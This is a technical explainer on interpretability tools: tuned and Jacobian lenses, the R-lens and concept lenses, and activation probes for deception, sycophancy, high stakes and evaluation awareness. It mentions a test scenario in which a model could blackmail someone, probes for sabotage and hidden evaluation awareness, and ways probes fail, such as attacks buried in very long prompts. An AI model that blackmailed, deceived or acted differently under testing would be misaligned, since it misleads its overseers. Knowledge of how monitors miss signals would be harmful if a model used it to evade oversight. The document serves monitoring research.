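HeadLens, which Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, developed to study how models count objects in images, keeps W_O. The product p = W_O z, using only the part of W_O that belongs to the head, is exactly what the head adds to the stream. HeadLens decodes it with a tuned lens:

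softmax(W_U norm(A p + b)).

The method trains one map per layer, defined by A and b, on the output of the whole attention block, then applies it to each head. Because the heads share this map, it isn't trained to make any particular head's output imitate the final output.

Che and colleagues compared AttentionLens and HeadLens on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model for images and text with 784 attention heads, 28 in each of its 28 layers. The two methods need almost the same number of parameters because AttentionLens has many small maps and HeadLens has a few large ones.

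| | HeadLens | AttentionLens |
|---|---|---|
| Maps to train | 28, one per layer | 784, one per head |
| Parameters in total | About 360 million | About 362 million |
| Average rate at which a head's top token matches the model's answer | 15.7% | 40.5% |
| Time for one set of images | 38 seconds | 40 minutes |

The higher match rate is a fault. Che and colleagues had already measured how much each head matters by replacing its output with the output from an image with a different number of dots. Only 43 of the 784 heads had a substantial effect, yet AttentionLens made most heads in the second half of the model appear to produce the answer. Their vectors presumably contain something that correlates with the answer, and a map trained separately for each head can learn to extract it, whether or not W_O passes it on. HeadLens picked out a few heads in layer 26, which were among the most important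 in the replacement experiment. AttentionLens found them too, but along with hundreds of others.

HeadLens decodes what a head writes, but only the replacement experiment could show whether later layers use it, so Che and colleagues go too far when they conclude that HeadLens measures each head's causal contribution. The two methods agree on head 25 of layer 26, which ranked third in importance and whose top token was the right number 77 per cent of the time. But HeadLens alone would have missed head 10 of layer 18, which ranked fourth even though its top token was right only 3 per cent of the time. That head puts 94 per cent of its attention on the image, and it probably passes on visual information that later layers still have to turn into a number.

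HeadLens also inherits the tuned lens's bias towards the final answer. The offset b may be a bigger concern, because it is fitted to the combined output of 28 heads but HeadLens adds all of it to each head's output. If a head writes very little, b dominates the sum, normalization scales the sum up, and the decoded tokens are much the same for every input. An easy safeguard is to decode b by itself and discount any token that also appears there.

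### Reading the weights with no activation at all

One can also decode a head's OV matrix or a neuron's output weights directly, without giving the model any input. This works most simply for neurons. An MLP's update is a weighted sum,

MLP(h) = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + …,

where a_i is how strongly neuron i responds to the present text and w_i is its output vector, which never changes. The vector w_i has the same size as an activation, so the logit lens can read it. The tokens at the top of the ranking for W_U w_i are those that the neuron promotes when a_i is positive, and the tokens at the bottom are those it suppresses. In many recent models a_i can also be negative, in which case the two lists change places, so it is worth looking at both.

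An attention head has a matrix, OV, instead of a single output vector, so decoding it takes an extra step. One option is to take a token's starting vector e and compute W_U OV e, which gives the words the head would promote if it attended to that token in its raw form. This works best in early layers, because later activations differ greatly from the starting vectors. Another option is to split OV into pairs of directions by singular value decomposition. Each pair has one direction that the head responds to and one that it writes, and a lens can decode the written one. A head in Llama-2-7b has at most 128 such pairs, and the strongest few often account for much of what it does.

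All of this has the same problem as the logit lens on early layers. In the toy example with two tokens, a neuron with the output vector (0, 2) writes "spider" if its layer stores that concept along the second axis, but W_U alone would decode the vector as "eight". The Jacobian lens, which accounts for the later layers, would return "spider". Its formula doesn't require the vector to be an activation, so it can also decode output weights from the middle of a model, where W_U alone is least reliable.

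By decoding weights, a researcher can go through every neuron and head in a model once, store the results, and search them for words such as "fake" or "blackmail" without having to think of a prompt that would bring those concepts up. However, output weights show only what a component writes, not when it writes it. A neuron whose output decodes to "spider" might respond to arachnids, to web crawlers or to both, and it might respond so rarely or so weakly that it never affects an answer. The stored results are therefore best treated as leads to check by running text through the model and recording what makes each component respond.

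### Whether the chosen heads do only one job

The same issue is behind the main objection to the head concept lens. Feucht and colleagues selected its heads for their behaviour on one artificial task, copying a repeated word. A head that scores well on that task may do different things on ordinary text, and it uses the same OV matrix for all of them.

Feucht and colleagues' results suggest that concept heads and token heads are not fully separate. In each of the four models they studied, a few heads ranked in the top 64 for both concept copying and token copying. In OLMo-2-7b, removing the concept heads also impaired the copying of nonsense, which should not depend on them. In Pythia-6.9b, removing the token heads also impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms. The researchers have no good explanation for this, but suggest that the two types may be partly fused in Pythia because it was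 trained on much less text than the other models.

Concept heads also overlap with function vector heads, which carry information about the task, such as giving the opposite of a word. The two groups seem to play mostly different roles. Transferring the outputs of concept heads from one translation prompt to another changes the word, while transferring those of function vector heads can change the language. But in both Llama models, the head with the highest concept score also has by far the highest function vector score. The lens includes this head's entire OV matrix, so a reading may contain some information about the task as well as the word's meaning.

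The lens also discards the query and key weights, which in the model direct a concept head mostly to the ends of words that it could copy. The lens applies the OV matrix to any activation, including those at commas or in the middle of a calculation, which these heads might never attend to. Normalization then scales up even a very weak result, so the lens returns a ranked list of words whether or not there was anything to read. Comparing the readings with those from unrelated text is sensible, as with the logit lens.

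A better way to judge a head is to look at what it does across a large sample of text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive tool for this, built at Anthropic and modelled on displays that had proved useful for neurons. For a chosen head, the tool shows the dataset passages where it is most active, where it attends in them, and measures such as how strongly it behaves like an induction head. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced ready-made displays for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability research. Someone building a concept lens could look up the top few dozen heads there and drop those that mostly do something else. It is an open question whether a lens made from the remaining heads would read concepts better.

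The evidence for the method is also narrow. The copying experiments cover four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the vector arithmetic experiments cover only Llama-2-7b, which dates from 2023. The tests use everyday words, capital cities and grammatical forms. They include none of the concepts a safety audit would look for, such as deception or awareness of being tested, and those may not behave like the meaning of a single word.

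Moreover, the heads were selected for copying words in the prompt. When the model infers a concept, such as "spider" from the question about the animal that spins webs, the prompt has no such word for the heads to copy. Feucht and colleagues' translation experiment suggests that the heads can carry a meaning independently of the word that expressed it, so the lens may well show "spider" too, but their experiments don't test this.

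## Allowing for the later layers: the Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens to find words, such as "spider", that a model computes in an intermediate step but that appear in neither its input nor its output. The logit lens skips the later layers, and the tuned lens imitates the output they produce. The Jacobian lens measures what the later layers do to an activation by changing the activation slightly and following the change to the end of the network.

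### From a small change to a list of words

Adding a tiny amount to one number in the activation h at layer ℓ and position t slightly changes what each later layer computes. The activations near the end of the network therefore shift, both at position t and at later positions that attend to it. If the change is small enough, the shift is proportional to it. This proportional part is called the first-order effect, and the Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, with one column for each number in the early activation and one row for each number in the late one.

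Every text gives a separate Jacobian for each pair of positions. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over all pairs in which the late position t′ is the same as t or comes after it, and then over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, sampled from text similar to a model's training data:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t.

This gives one square matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers that follow. The lens multiplies an activation by the matrix and then applies the model's usual output step:

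J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

Changing the numbers one at a time would be far too slow. The actual procedure uses backward passes, the same operation that computes derivatives when a network is trained:

1. Run the model on a prompt and store the activations at every layer.
2. Choose one number in the late activation and add up its values at all positions. A backward pass gives the derivative of this sum with respect to every earlier activation.
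3. Average the derivatives over the positions in the prompt. This gives one row of the matrix for every layer at once.
4. Repeat for each number in the late activation, then average the finished matrices over all prompts.

The sum in step 2 makes the matrix larger by a constant factor than an average would, but the final normalization removes the difference.

*U-Space* points out that the matrix is specific to one version of one model. Ready-made lenses exist for several open models. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* introduces an interactive version, using the question about the animal that spins webs as an example. A Qwen model answers the question without writing out any reasoning.

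### The toy example, continued

In the earlier example, the rows of W_U were (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "eight", and a middle layer produced h = (0.2, 1.0). The logit lens returned "eight", which is wrong if this layer stores "spider" along the second axis and later layers move it to the first. In that case, a small change along the second axis shifts the late activation along the first, and the other way round, so

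J = [[0, 1], [1, 0]].

Multiplying h by J swaps its two numbers to give (1.0, 0.2). The scores are now 1.0 for "spider" and 0.2 for "eight", so the lens returns "spider". If the later layers had left the axes unchanged, J would have been the identity matrix and "eight" would still have had the higher score.

One can also multiply W_U by J beforehand. Each row of the product W_U J is the J-lens vector for one token, the direction along which the lens measures that token in this layer's activations. Here W_U is the identity matrix, so the J-lens vector for "spider" is (0, 1). Its dot product with h is 1.0, the same score as before. One dot product is therefore enough to test for a single word, without ranking the vocabulary. In a real model, the final normalization also multiplies each number by a learned constant, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* includes these constants in the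 vector.

Researchers also use J-lens vectors to edit activations. Adding a concept's vector strengthens the concept, and removing the activation's component along that vector weakens it. To replace "spider" with "ant", Gurnee and colleagues write the activation as a combination of the two words' J-lens vectors plus a remainder orthogonal to both, then swap the two coefficients and leave the remainder unchanged.

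A ranked list often contains near-duplicates, such as "spider" and "spiders", because their vectors point in similar directions. Gurnee and colleagues get a less repetitive list by looking for a small set of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, whose weighted sum, with no negative weights, comes closest to the activation. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. The closest sum accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving the rest undescribed.

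### Why the lens averages over many texts

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general readiness to say a word with whatever it is using the word for in that text. Suppose that, on the prompt about legs, strengthening "spider" also strengthens "eight" because later layers are looking up the answer. The Jacobian for that prompt might be

[[0, 1], [1, 1.5]],

which turns h into (1.0, 1.7) and puts "eight" back on top. If this is the only prompt in a thousand that asks about spiders' legs, the 1.5 shrinks to 0.0015 in the average, and "spider" wins by 1.0 to about 0.2. The link from "spider" to the word "spider" survives because it holds in most contexts.

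Averaging also removes real effects that occur only in unusual contexts. If a model uses one direction for a concept in computer code and another everywhere else, the average will mostly reflect the more common direction.

### Why a derivative differs from a regression

The tuned lens also multiplies each activation by a single matrix per layer, so it may seem odd that it gives such different readings.

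For example, let x be the strength of "spider", which is 0 in most texts and 1 in a few, and suppose the later layers add "eight" to the output only when x is above 0.5. A regression gives a slope of 1, because "eight" is added in the texts where x is 1 and not in the others. The derivative is zero at both values, because a tiny change in x doesn't cross the threshold. The regression therefore translates "spider" into "eight", while the average derivative doesn't.

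This explanation depends on how activations are distributed. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) show that if activations followed a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of a least-squares regression,

E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹,

where f is the function that the later layers compute. In the simple case, a Gaussian x would sometimes fall close to 0.5, where the derivative is enormous, and these few values would bring the average up to the regression slope. The identity also requires the late activation to depend on h alone. Gurnee and colleagues, who use it for a related method, note that neither condition holds exactly in a language model.

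Yan and colleagues treat the regression as the ideal and the Jacobian lens's difference from it as a bias. That seems backwards for reading intermediate concepts, because maps fitted to the output skip "spider". At least part of the difference is probably what makes the Jacobian lens useful.

Derivatives describe the effect of tiny changes, but the lens multiplies them by the whole activation, which assumes that the later layers respond in proportion to a change of any size. Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, the error from this approximation was larger for layers further from the end. They suggest this is one reason the lens reads early layers badly.

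### Choices in building the lens

Gurnee and colleagues tried several variants of the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most made little difference. Although the formula refers to the final layer, their standard lens for this model follows changes only up to the layer before it. Including the final layer sometimes added meaningless tokens to the readings, perhaps because that layer mainly adjusts the probabilities of the next token.

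A change to an activation affects what attention heads copy from that position and can also affect how strongly they attend to it. Researchers can exclude the change in attention from the Jacobian by setting the derivatives through the query and key weights to zero. In some tests, removing the directions found this way had a larger effect on the model's output.

Ten prompts are enough for the Jacobian lens to outperform the other lenses, though the reference code suggests about a hundred. More prompts won't fix a lens that fails for other reasons. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* increased the number of sequences from 30 to 150, and the results barely changed. The Jacobian lens still ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested, and ranked it 11,184th at the first of them. The lens isn't meant to predict the answer, but it also did worse on a test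 that the author thought should favour it.

### How far ahead the lens looks

Because the average includes later positions, the lens can reveal a word that the model may output several sentences later. This is an advantage over the logit lens for a fact like Michael Jordan's sport, since "basketball" is rarely the next word after his name but often appears soon afterwards. In principle, the lens could reflect effects up to 127 tokens ahead, the longest distance between two tokens in its prompts.

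In practice, most of the influence is between positions that are much closer together. Yan and colleagues measured the size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions in Qwen3-8B and found that a small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. In many of these pairs, the two positions were the same or close together. The others involved a few special positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones.

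They then built lenses from selected pairs and tested them on six kinds of task with known intermediate concepts. The recall score in the table reflects how many combinations of layer and position had the right concept among the lens's top ten tokens.

| Pairs of positions in the average | Recall score |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Largest 20 per cent of Jacobians | 22.1 |
| Largest 1 per cent of Jacobians | 16.5 |
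| Same position only | 17.1 |
| All except the same position | 15.0 |

A lens built only from effects at the same position did almost as well as the full lens, so much of what the lens finds doesn't depend on effects at later positions. Those later effects also carry information, since a lens built from them alone kept most of the full lens's score. Discarding the smaller Jacobians helped on average, but not on questions with a hidden step, like the one about spiders, where the score went from 16.6 to 16.4. These results come from one model and 200 prompts, and Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished.

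### Which layers it can read

The Jacobian lens works over a limited range of layers. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" at later layers and "seven" later still. In the last few layers it showed "edly", the rest of the word.

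In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens is useful from about 38 to 92 per cent of the model's depth. In the first third, its readings are mostly noise, and its vectors lie in a small part of activation space, nearly at right angles to the logit lens's directions. It improves most on the logit lens between about 38 and 58 per cent, where it finds intermediate words that the logit lens mostly misses. The logit lens starts to find these words from about 62 per cent, and in the last few layers both lenses converge on the next token.

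These percentages may not apply to other models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applied them to a different model, with lenses at 63 layers. This kept the researchers from choosing the layers that gave the best results, but it assumes that processing is divided among the layers in the same way in both models. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* more safely identified the range for each of its five models before running any tests, using the geometry of the lens and how long readings persisted.

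### Repairing the early layers

The noise in early layers could mean that those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or that the lens fails to read what is there. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), in *R-lens*, suspected that the lens was at fault, because errors can build up as derivatives pass back through dozens of layers. They changed only the method's backward pass.

Many MLPs contain a function that multiplies its input x by a factor s(x) between 0 and 1. When x is 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The derivative there is 1.09, because s(x) also grows with x, and multiplying it by the input gives 2.18, which is too high. The R-lens treats s(x) as a constant during the backward pass, so it gets 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, the actual output. It does the same with the scale factor in normalization. MLPs also often multiply two quantities together, and ordinary derivatives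 then count the product twice, once for each quantity, so the R-lens halves both contributions. The result is closer to what the layers pass on, though it is no longer strictly the effect of a small change.

The R-lens often shows a concept at an earlier layer than the Jacobian lens does. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, but the Jacobian lens did not show it until layer 14. On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, and the Jacobian lens never showed the correct spelling at that position. The advantage grew with model size, from no improvement on the smallest models to the largest improvement on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

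Blank and colleagues conclude that early layers contain concepts the model could express. Their examples support this, as do tests in which removing the R-lens directions reduced accuracy. But when the R-lens finds "Japan" at the word "sushi" in an early layer, the model may retrieve that fact whenever it reads the word, whatever the question. Concepts that the R-lens finds in early layers usually appear in the Jacobian lens in later ones, so the R-lens is most useful for tracing when a concept first appears. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matching pairs of the two lenses for eight models, which makes them easy to compare.

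The J++ lens, announced in October in *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026), also changes the averaging. The original lens weights all positions in the fitting texts equally, although some contribute very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens groups similar activations at each layer, computes a Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard groups that give poor readings. The method also adopts the R-lens rules and filters out spurious tokens. It still produces one matrix per layer, so it can replace the Jacobian lens without other changes.

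Ayonrinde and Lindsey report, as a preliminary result, that the J++ lens finds intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens. Learning the weights requires a training objective, which the original method avoided. The risk from this is much smaller than with a tuned lens because there are only a few weights to learn, but anyone using the J++ lens should still check what objective they were trained on.

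### Concepts that take several tokens

Each J-lens vector belongs to one token, so the lens can only show a word made of several tokens in pieces. When Gurnee and colleagues tested a model in a scenario where it could blackmail someone, the lens showed "black" and "ext", which are probably the beginnings of "blackmail" and "extortion", though a reader could take "black" for a colour. The lens can't simply use the derivative of a whole phrase's probability, because the model has to produce the first token before it assigns a probability to the second.

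Gurnee and colleagues tried two solutions. Their template lens covers a fixed list of about 12,700 words. For each word, Claude writes passages that lead up to it and stop just before it. The word's direction is the model's average activation at that point, corrected for what all such passages have in common. The template lens found "blackmail" in the same scenario, and its accuracy hardly depended on how many tokens a word took. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped to the answer in early layers, presumably because both rely on what usually precedes an output. Their oracle lens uses two additional models, trained to describe an activation in free-form phrases. One of these phrases was "personal leverage over him".

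The multi-token Concept Lens, from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, avoids both the fixed list and the extra models. It first takes tokens from the Jacobian lens's ranking and prompts the language model to complete each one into a concept, given the original text. The token "black" might yield "black hole" and "black coffee". It then places each candidate in a short text that contains an instruction to remember the concept, followed by the statement that the capital of France is Paris. The activations on that unrelated statement, minus their usual values, give a vector for the candidate. The method multiplies this vector and the original activation by their layers' Jacobian matrices, and ranks candidates by how closely the two results align.

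In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated intermediate concept is "black hole". The Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth, while the Concept Lens ranked "black hole" first. Across five models and 2,400 such prompts, the Concept Lens placed the right concept in its top ten at some layer in 36.6 per cent of cases when built on the Jacobian lens and 54.5 per cent when built on the R-lens. The template lens did so in 21.7 per cent.

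Much of this difference comes from the choice of candidates, and finding the right candidate is harder than picking it from a list. Even when enlarged to 38,400 entries, the template lens's list contained only about a quarter of the right answers. When the researchers added the right answer to the candidates, the template lens succeeded in 68 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and the Concept Lens built on the Jacobian lens succeeded in 80 to 99 per cent.

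Using the original text to suggest candidates raises another concern, because a language model could guess "black hole" from the question without using the activation. The second stage guards against this by ignoring the probability the first stage gave each candidate. When the researchers kept the candidates fixed but substituted an activation from a different question, the ranking moved towards the concept that the other question required. Still, a concept that the text doesn't hint at may never become a candidate, and auditors often most want to find such concepts.

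### Dependence on the fitting text

Gurnee and colleagues found that restricting the kind of text used to build the lens did not meaningfully improve its accuracy. But the choice of text can change which words the lens returns. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, built separate Jacobian lenses from English and Chinese web pages and applied both to the same activations. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the United Kingdom, the English lens returned "London" and the Chinese lens returned "伦敦", the city's Chinese name.

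On 80 prompts, the two lenses gave different top tokens in 51 to 80 per cent of cases on Qwen3.5-9B, depending on the layer, and in 64 to 100 per cent on Ministral-3-8B. Two Ministral lenses built from different texts in the same language gave different top tokens in only 1 to 10 per cent of cases. Using 300 texts instead of 100 made little difference on Qwen. English and German lenses also differed often, so the result isn't limited to languages with different scripts.

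Researchers have often taken English words in a lens as evidence that a model thinks in English, and Gurnee et al. interpreted readings from a Chinese prompt this way. But He et al. show that the language of the words can come from the lens, so this kind of reading can't settle which language, if any, a model thinks in.

To find out whether two such lenses agree on meaning, He and colleagues split up the rows of W_U. They trained a sparse autoencoder to write each row as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary,

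w_v = μ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + r_v,

where w_v is the row for token v, μ is the average row, each d is a direction that many tokens can share, each z is its weight in this row, and r_v is the remainder. Because a token's score is a dot product with its row, the score splits into the same parts. In the London example, the same direction contributed most to the scores of both names, which suggests that the lenses had found the same concept in different languages.

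When the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens, the same direction contributed most to both scores in 44 per cent of cases on Qwen and about 60 per cent on Ministral. In the rest, the top tokens may have differed in more than language. The exact percentages depend on the dictionary, because retraining it from a different random start can divide the rows differently.

The dictionary in *Sparse Readout Prism* describes the rows of W_U, but in the current recipe it is also trained to preserve the scores of the model's top tokens on a sample of English text. An earlier abstract's description of the decomposition as using only the model's weights is therefore nearly, but not fully, accurate. The dictionary is still independent of the text used to build the lenses, which is all the comparison requires.

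The same problem could affect safety audits. A lens fitted on text that often discusses tests and oversight might show words such as "fake" more readily, even on activations that another lens would read differently. He and colleagues propose testing this by varying how often the fitting text mentions oversight. Until someone does, an auditor can fit two lenses on different kinds of text and give more weight to words that both lenses show.

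## Training a probe for a chosen concept

Lenses return words, but no single word describes many of the things a safety team wants to detect. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) studies one example, conversations in which a model's actions could have serious consequences, such as a request to assess whether a dam will fail. To detect these with a lens, one would have to pick related words and combine their scores, and the result would depend on which words were picked. For example, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* used the Jacobian lens to predict when a model would produce a marker of evaluation awareness. Anthropic's method of reading the lens gave a median score of 0.531 across four benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance, while an extended list of words gave 0.717.

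A linear probe needs labelled examples instead of a word, and it can find a concept even when the model isn't ready to say anything about it. For example, a probe trained on activations labelled with the true character count might have found the running count that the Jacobian lens missed. But training finds whatever separates the examples, which may not be the concept the researcher had in mind.

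If there is a word for the concept, a lens may work better than a probe. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested whether the true answer was present in the activations of the model Minerva-7B for 29 questions it had answered wrongly. The Jacobian lens found the answer in 25 cases, and a linear probe at the same layers found it in 14. The probe also gave a positive result in 5 of 20 control cases. The probe found 18 answers at its best layer, and the remaining difference from the lens could have been due to chance.

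### Collecting examples

The definition of a concept like deception determines many of the labels. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) say that a model lies when it makes a false statement while believing it to be false. A model that plays a flat-earther and takes on the character's beliefs is therefore not lying when it says the Earth is flat. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, counts that statement as a lie, because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant and can still mislead a user. A probe trained on labels from one definition may therefore appear to fail when tested on labels from the other.

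The examples should come in pairs that differ in the concept and, as far as possible, in nothing else. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built pairs for three concepts on Llama-3.1-8B. For deception, they took 306 true statements and cut off the last five words of each. They put each shortened statement, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", at the start of the model's reply, once after a system prompt that calls the model honest and once after one that calls it deceptive. Because the statement is the same both times, any difference between its activations must come from the prompt. For high stakes, the two members of a pair share a situation but not its wording. For sycophancy, a user who claims to be a professor says that Bishkek is in Germany, and the reply either agrees or says that it is in Kyrgyzstan.

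The sycophancy examples needed an extra precaution, because a probe could succeed by detecting disagreement if every honest reply contradicted the user. Bajwa and Poesio therefore included honest replies that agreed with a user who was right, and these made up about 29 per cent of the honest examples. They did not measure whether the probe distinguishes honest agreement from sycophantic agreement, so it may still rely partly on agreement.

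### Recording activations and choosing a layer

The next step is to run each text through the model once, with the model's weights fixed, and save its activations at every layer. Some tokens are best left out. For the deception pairs, Bajwa and Poesio used activations only from the truncated statement, because the system prompt contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", which would reveal the label. For the high-stakes pairs, they used the whole message except for formatting tokens, which made up 53 per cent of the text and were the same in both classes.

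To choose a layer, they fitted a simple probe at each one and tested it on held-out training pairs, repeating this five times with different pairs. They took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means guessing, and near 0 means the probe ranks examples backwards. Out of 32 layers, they chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes.

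Choosing a layer with held-back pairs can go wrong, because those pairs contain the same accidental clues as the training pairs. When von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt two earlier deception probes on an 80-layer model, this method gave layers 4 and 5, where the activations probably still reflect mostly the wording. Using a separate set of role-play scenarios to choose gave layers 22 and 36.

The final test likewise needs data of a different kind, because testing on held-back pairs alone can make a probe look perfect. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiment, three of the five deception probes ranked held-back pairs perfectly. On scenarios in which the honest and deceptive replies again had identical wording, all but one scored above 0.95. But on a set called Roleplaying, where a character has a reason to lie and the reply is true or false, the best probe scored only 0.706.

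### Fitting the direction

A linear probe consists of a weight for each number in the activation h, collected in a vector w, and an offset b. Logistic regression converts the weighted sum into a probability:

P(concept | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Training adjusts w and b to make the following quantity as small as possible, with y = +1 for examples that have the concept and y = −1 for those that don't:

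average of log(1 + e^(−y(w · h + b))) + λ‖w‖².

The average is close to zero when every example lies far on its correct side, and it grows with each example on the wrong side. The last term penalises large weights, which matters because an activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so many directions perfectly separate a training set of only a few hundred pairs. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect sabotage and unspoken deception. It fits linear probes with the same kind of average at six layers, spaced from 30 to 90 per cent of the model's depth.

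The other common method involves no optimisation. It subtracts the average activation without the concept, μ₋, from the average activation with it, μ₊:

w = μ₊ − μ₋.

Suppose activations have two numbers, of which the first reflects how high the stakes are and the second how medical the topic is. One pair of texts is about a park and gives (3, 1) for the high-stakes version and (1, 1) for the low-stakes one. Another pair is about medicine and gives (5, 3) and (1, 3). The averages are μ₊ = (4, 2) and μ₋ = (1, 2), so

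w = (4, 2) − (1, 2) = (3, 0).

The topic cancels out because both texts in each pair share it. The probe classifies a text by taking the dot product of its activation with w and comparing the result with a threshold. The two averages score 12 and 3, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 7.5. A harmless medical question with the activation (1, 6) scores 3, so the probe correctly does not flag it.

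The two methods can give different directions even on good data. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) considers a model whose direction for truth overlaps with its direction for an unrelated feature. Logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction to cancel that feature's interference. This improves classification on similar texts, but w no longer matches the direction along which the model stores truth. The difference of means recovers that direction in this case. In the paper's experiments, the difference of means classified about as well as logistic regression and had a larger effect on the model's output.

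Bajwa and Poesio found much the same for deception and high stakes. Logistic regression was best at detecting the concept in unfamiliar texts, while adding the difference of means to activations had the largest effect on the model's own judgement of a text. The order reversed for sycophancy. These results fit Yao and colleagues' distinction between vectors that measure a concept and vectors that insert it.

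### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe scores every token it reads, but a user usually wants one verdict on the whole text. The simplest approach is to use only the last token's score, which works if the evidence is at the end or the model has carried it forward. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, where replies follow a template and differ only near the end, last-token probes did best. On real conversations about high-stakes matters, last-token probes did worst, with an AUROC of about 0.69, compared with 0.77 for the best probe that averaged over all tokens.

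Averaging has the opposite weakness: it can hide a few high scores in a long text. If 50 tokens score 10 and another 900,000 score 0, the average is 0.0006. Taking the maximum instead would catch those 50 tokens, but every additional token is another chance of a false alarm.

An attention probe learns how much each token should count. It has two learned vectors, q and v, and computes

score = a₁(v · h₁) + … + a_n(v · h_n), where a_t = e^(q · h_t) / (e^(q · h₁) + … + e^(q · h_n)).

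The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what counts as evidence at that token. On one sycophantic reply, the attention probe put 38 per cent of its weight on the token that repeated the user's wrong answer. In tests by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, averaging across tokens worked better than last-token probes on one collection of datasets and worse on another. Attention probes with eight sets of these vectors mostly did about as well as the better of the two, so they are a reasonable default when nobody knows where in a text the evidence will be.

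They can still fail on long texts, because the weights must add up to one. Suppose a suspicious token gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. It gets 60 per cent of the total weight in a text of 100 tokens, but less than 0.02 per cent in a text of 900,000. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind saw this effect in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then hid such requests in very long prompts made up mostly of code.

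| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all scores | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest value of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Training with attention, then the highest score from each set of vectors | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within windows of ten tokens, then the highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

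The averaging probe missed only 14 per cent of short attacks, so length was the main cause of its failure. The windowed version did well because a short request can dominate a window of ten tokens, while a single odd token affects the window's score less than it would affect a maximum over single tokens. The attention versions first pass each activation through a small MLP, so the rows differ in more than how they combine tokens. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts also did well, missing 1.3 per cent of the attacks and flagging 1.2 per cent of harmless prompts.

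### What a probe can learn by mistake

In the toy example, the topic cancelled out because each high-stakes text had a low-stakes partner on the same subject. Suppose every high-stakes example is now strongly medical, with activations (3, 5) and (5, 7), and the low-stakes examples are unchanged. The averages are then (4, 6) and (1, 2), the direction is (3, 4), and the halfway threshold is 23.5. The probe still classifies every training example correctly, but it also flags the harmless medical question at (1, 6), which scores 3 × 1 + 4 × 6 = 27.

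Probes in several published experiments seem to have detected something other than the intended concept. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject recognised lies about other subjects without error. However, every lie in the data followed a prompt that proposed a game of fiction, and every honest answer followed a short direct question. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have detected the game rather than a general signal for deception. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for harmful requests had an accuracy of 99 to 100 per cent on four standard datasets, but only 18 to 37 per cent once the researchers controlled for patterns in the wording. They traced the original accuracy to typical ways of phrasing instructions and to trigger words.

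Probes for evaluation awareness are especially prone to detecting format instead of the intended concept, because test questions usually have a distinctive format. A probe that separates exam problems from casual chat could be detecting multiple-choice formatting. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) proposes a design that separates the two by crossing purpose with format, so the data also include tests phrased as casual conversation and ordinary requests laid out like a benchmark. A probe for evaluation awareness should distinguish tests from ordinary requests in both formats.

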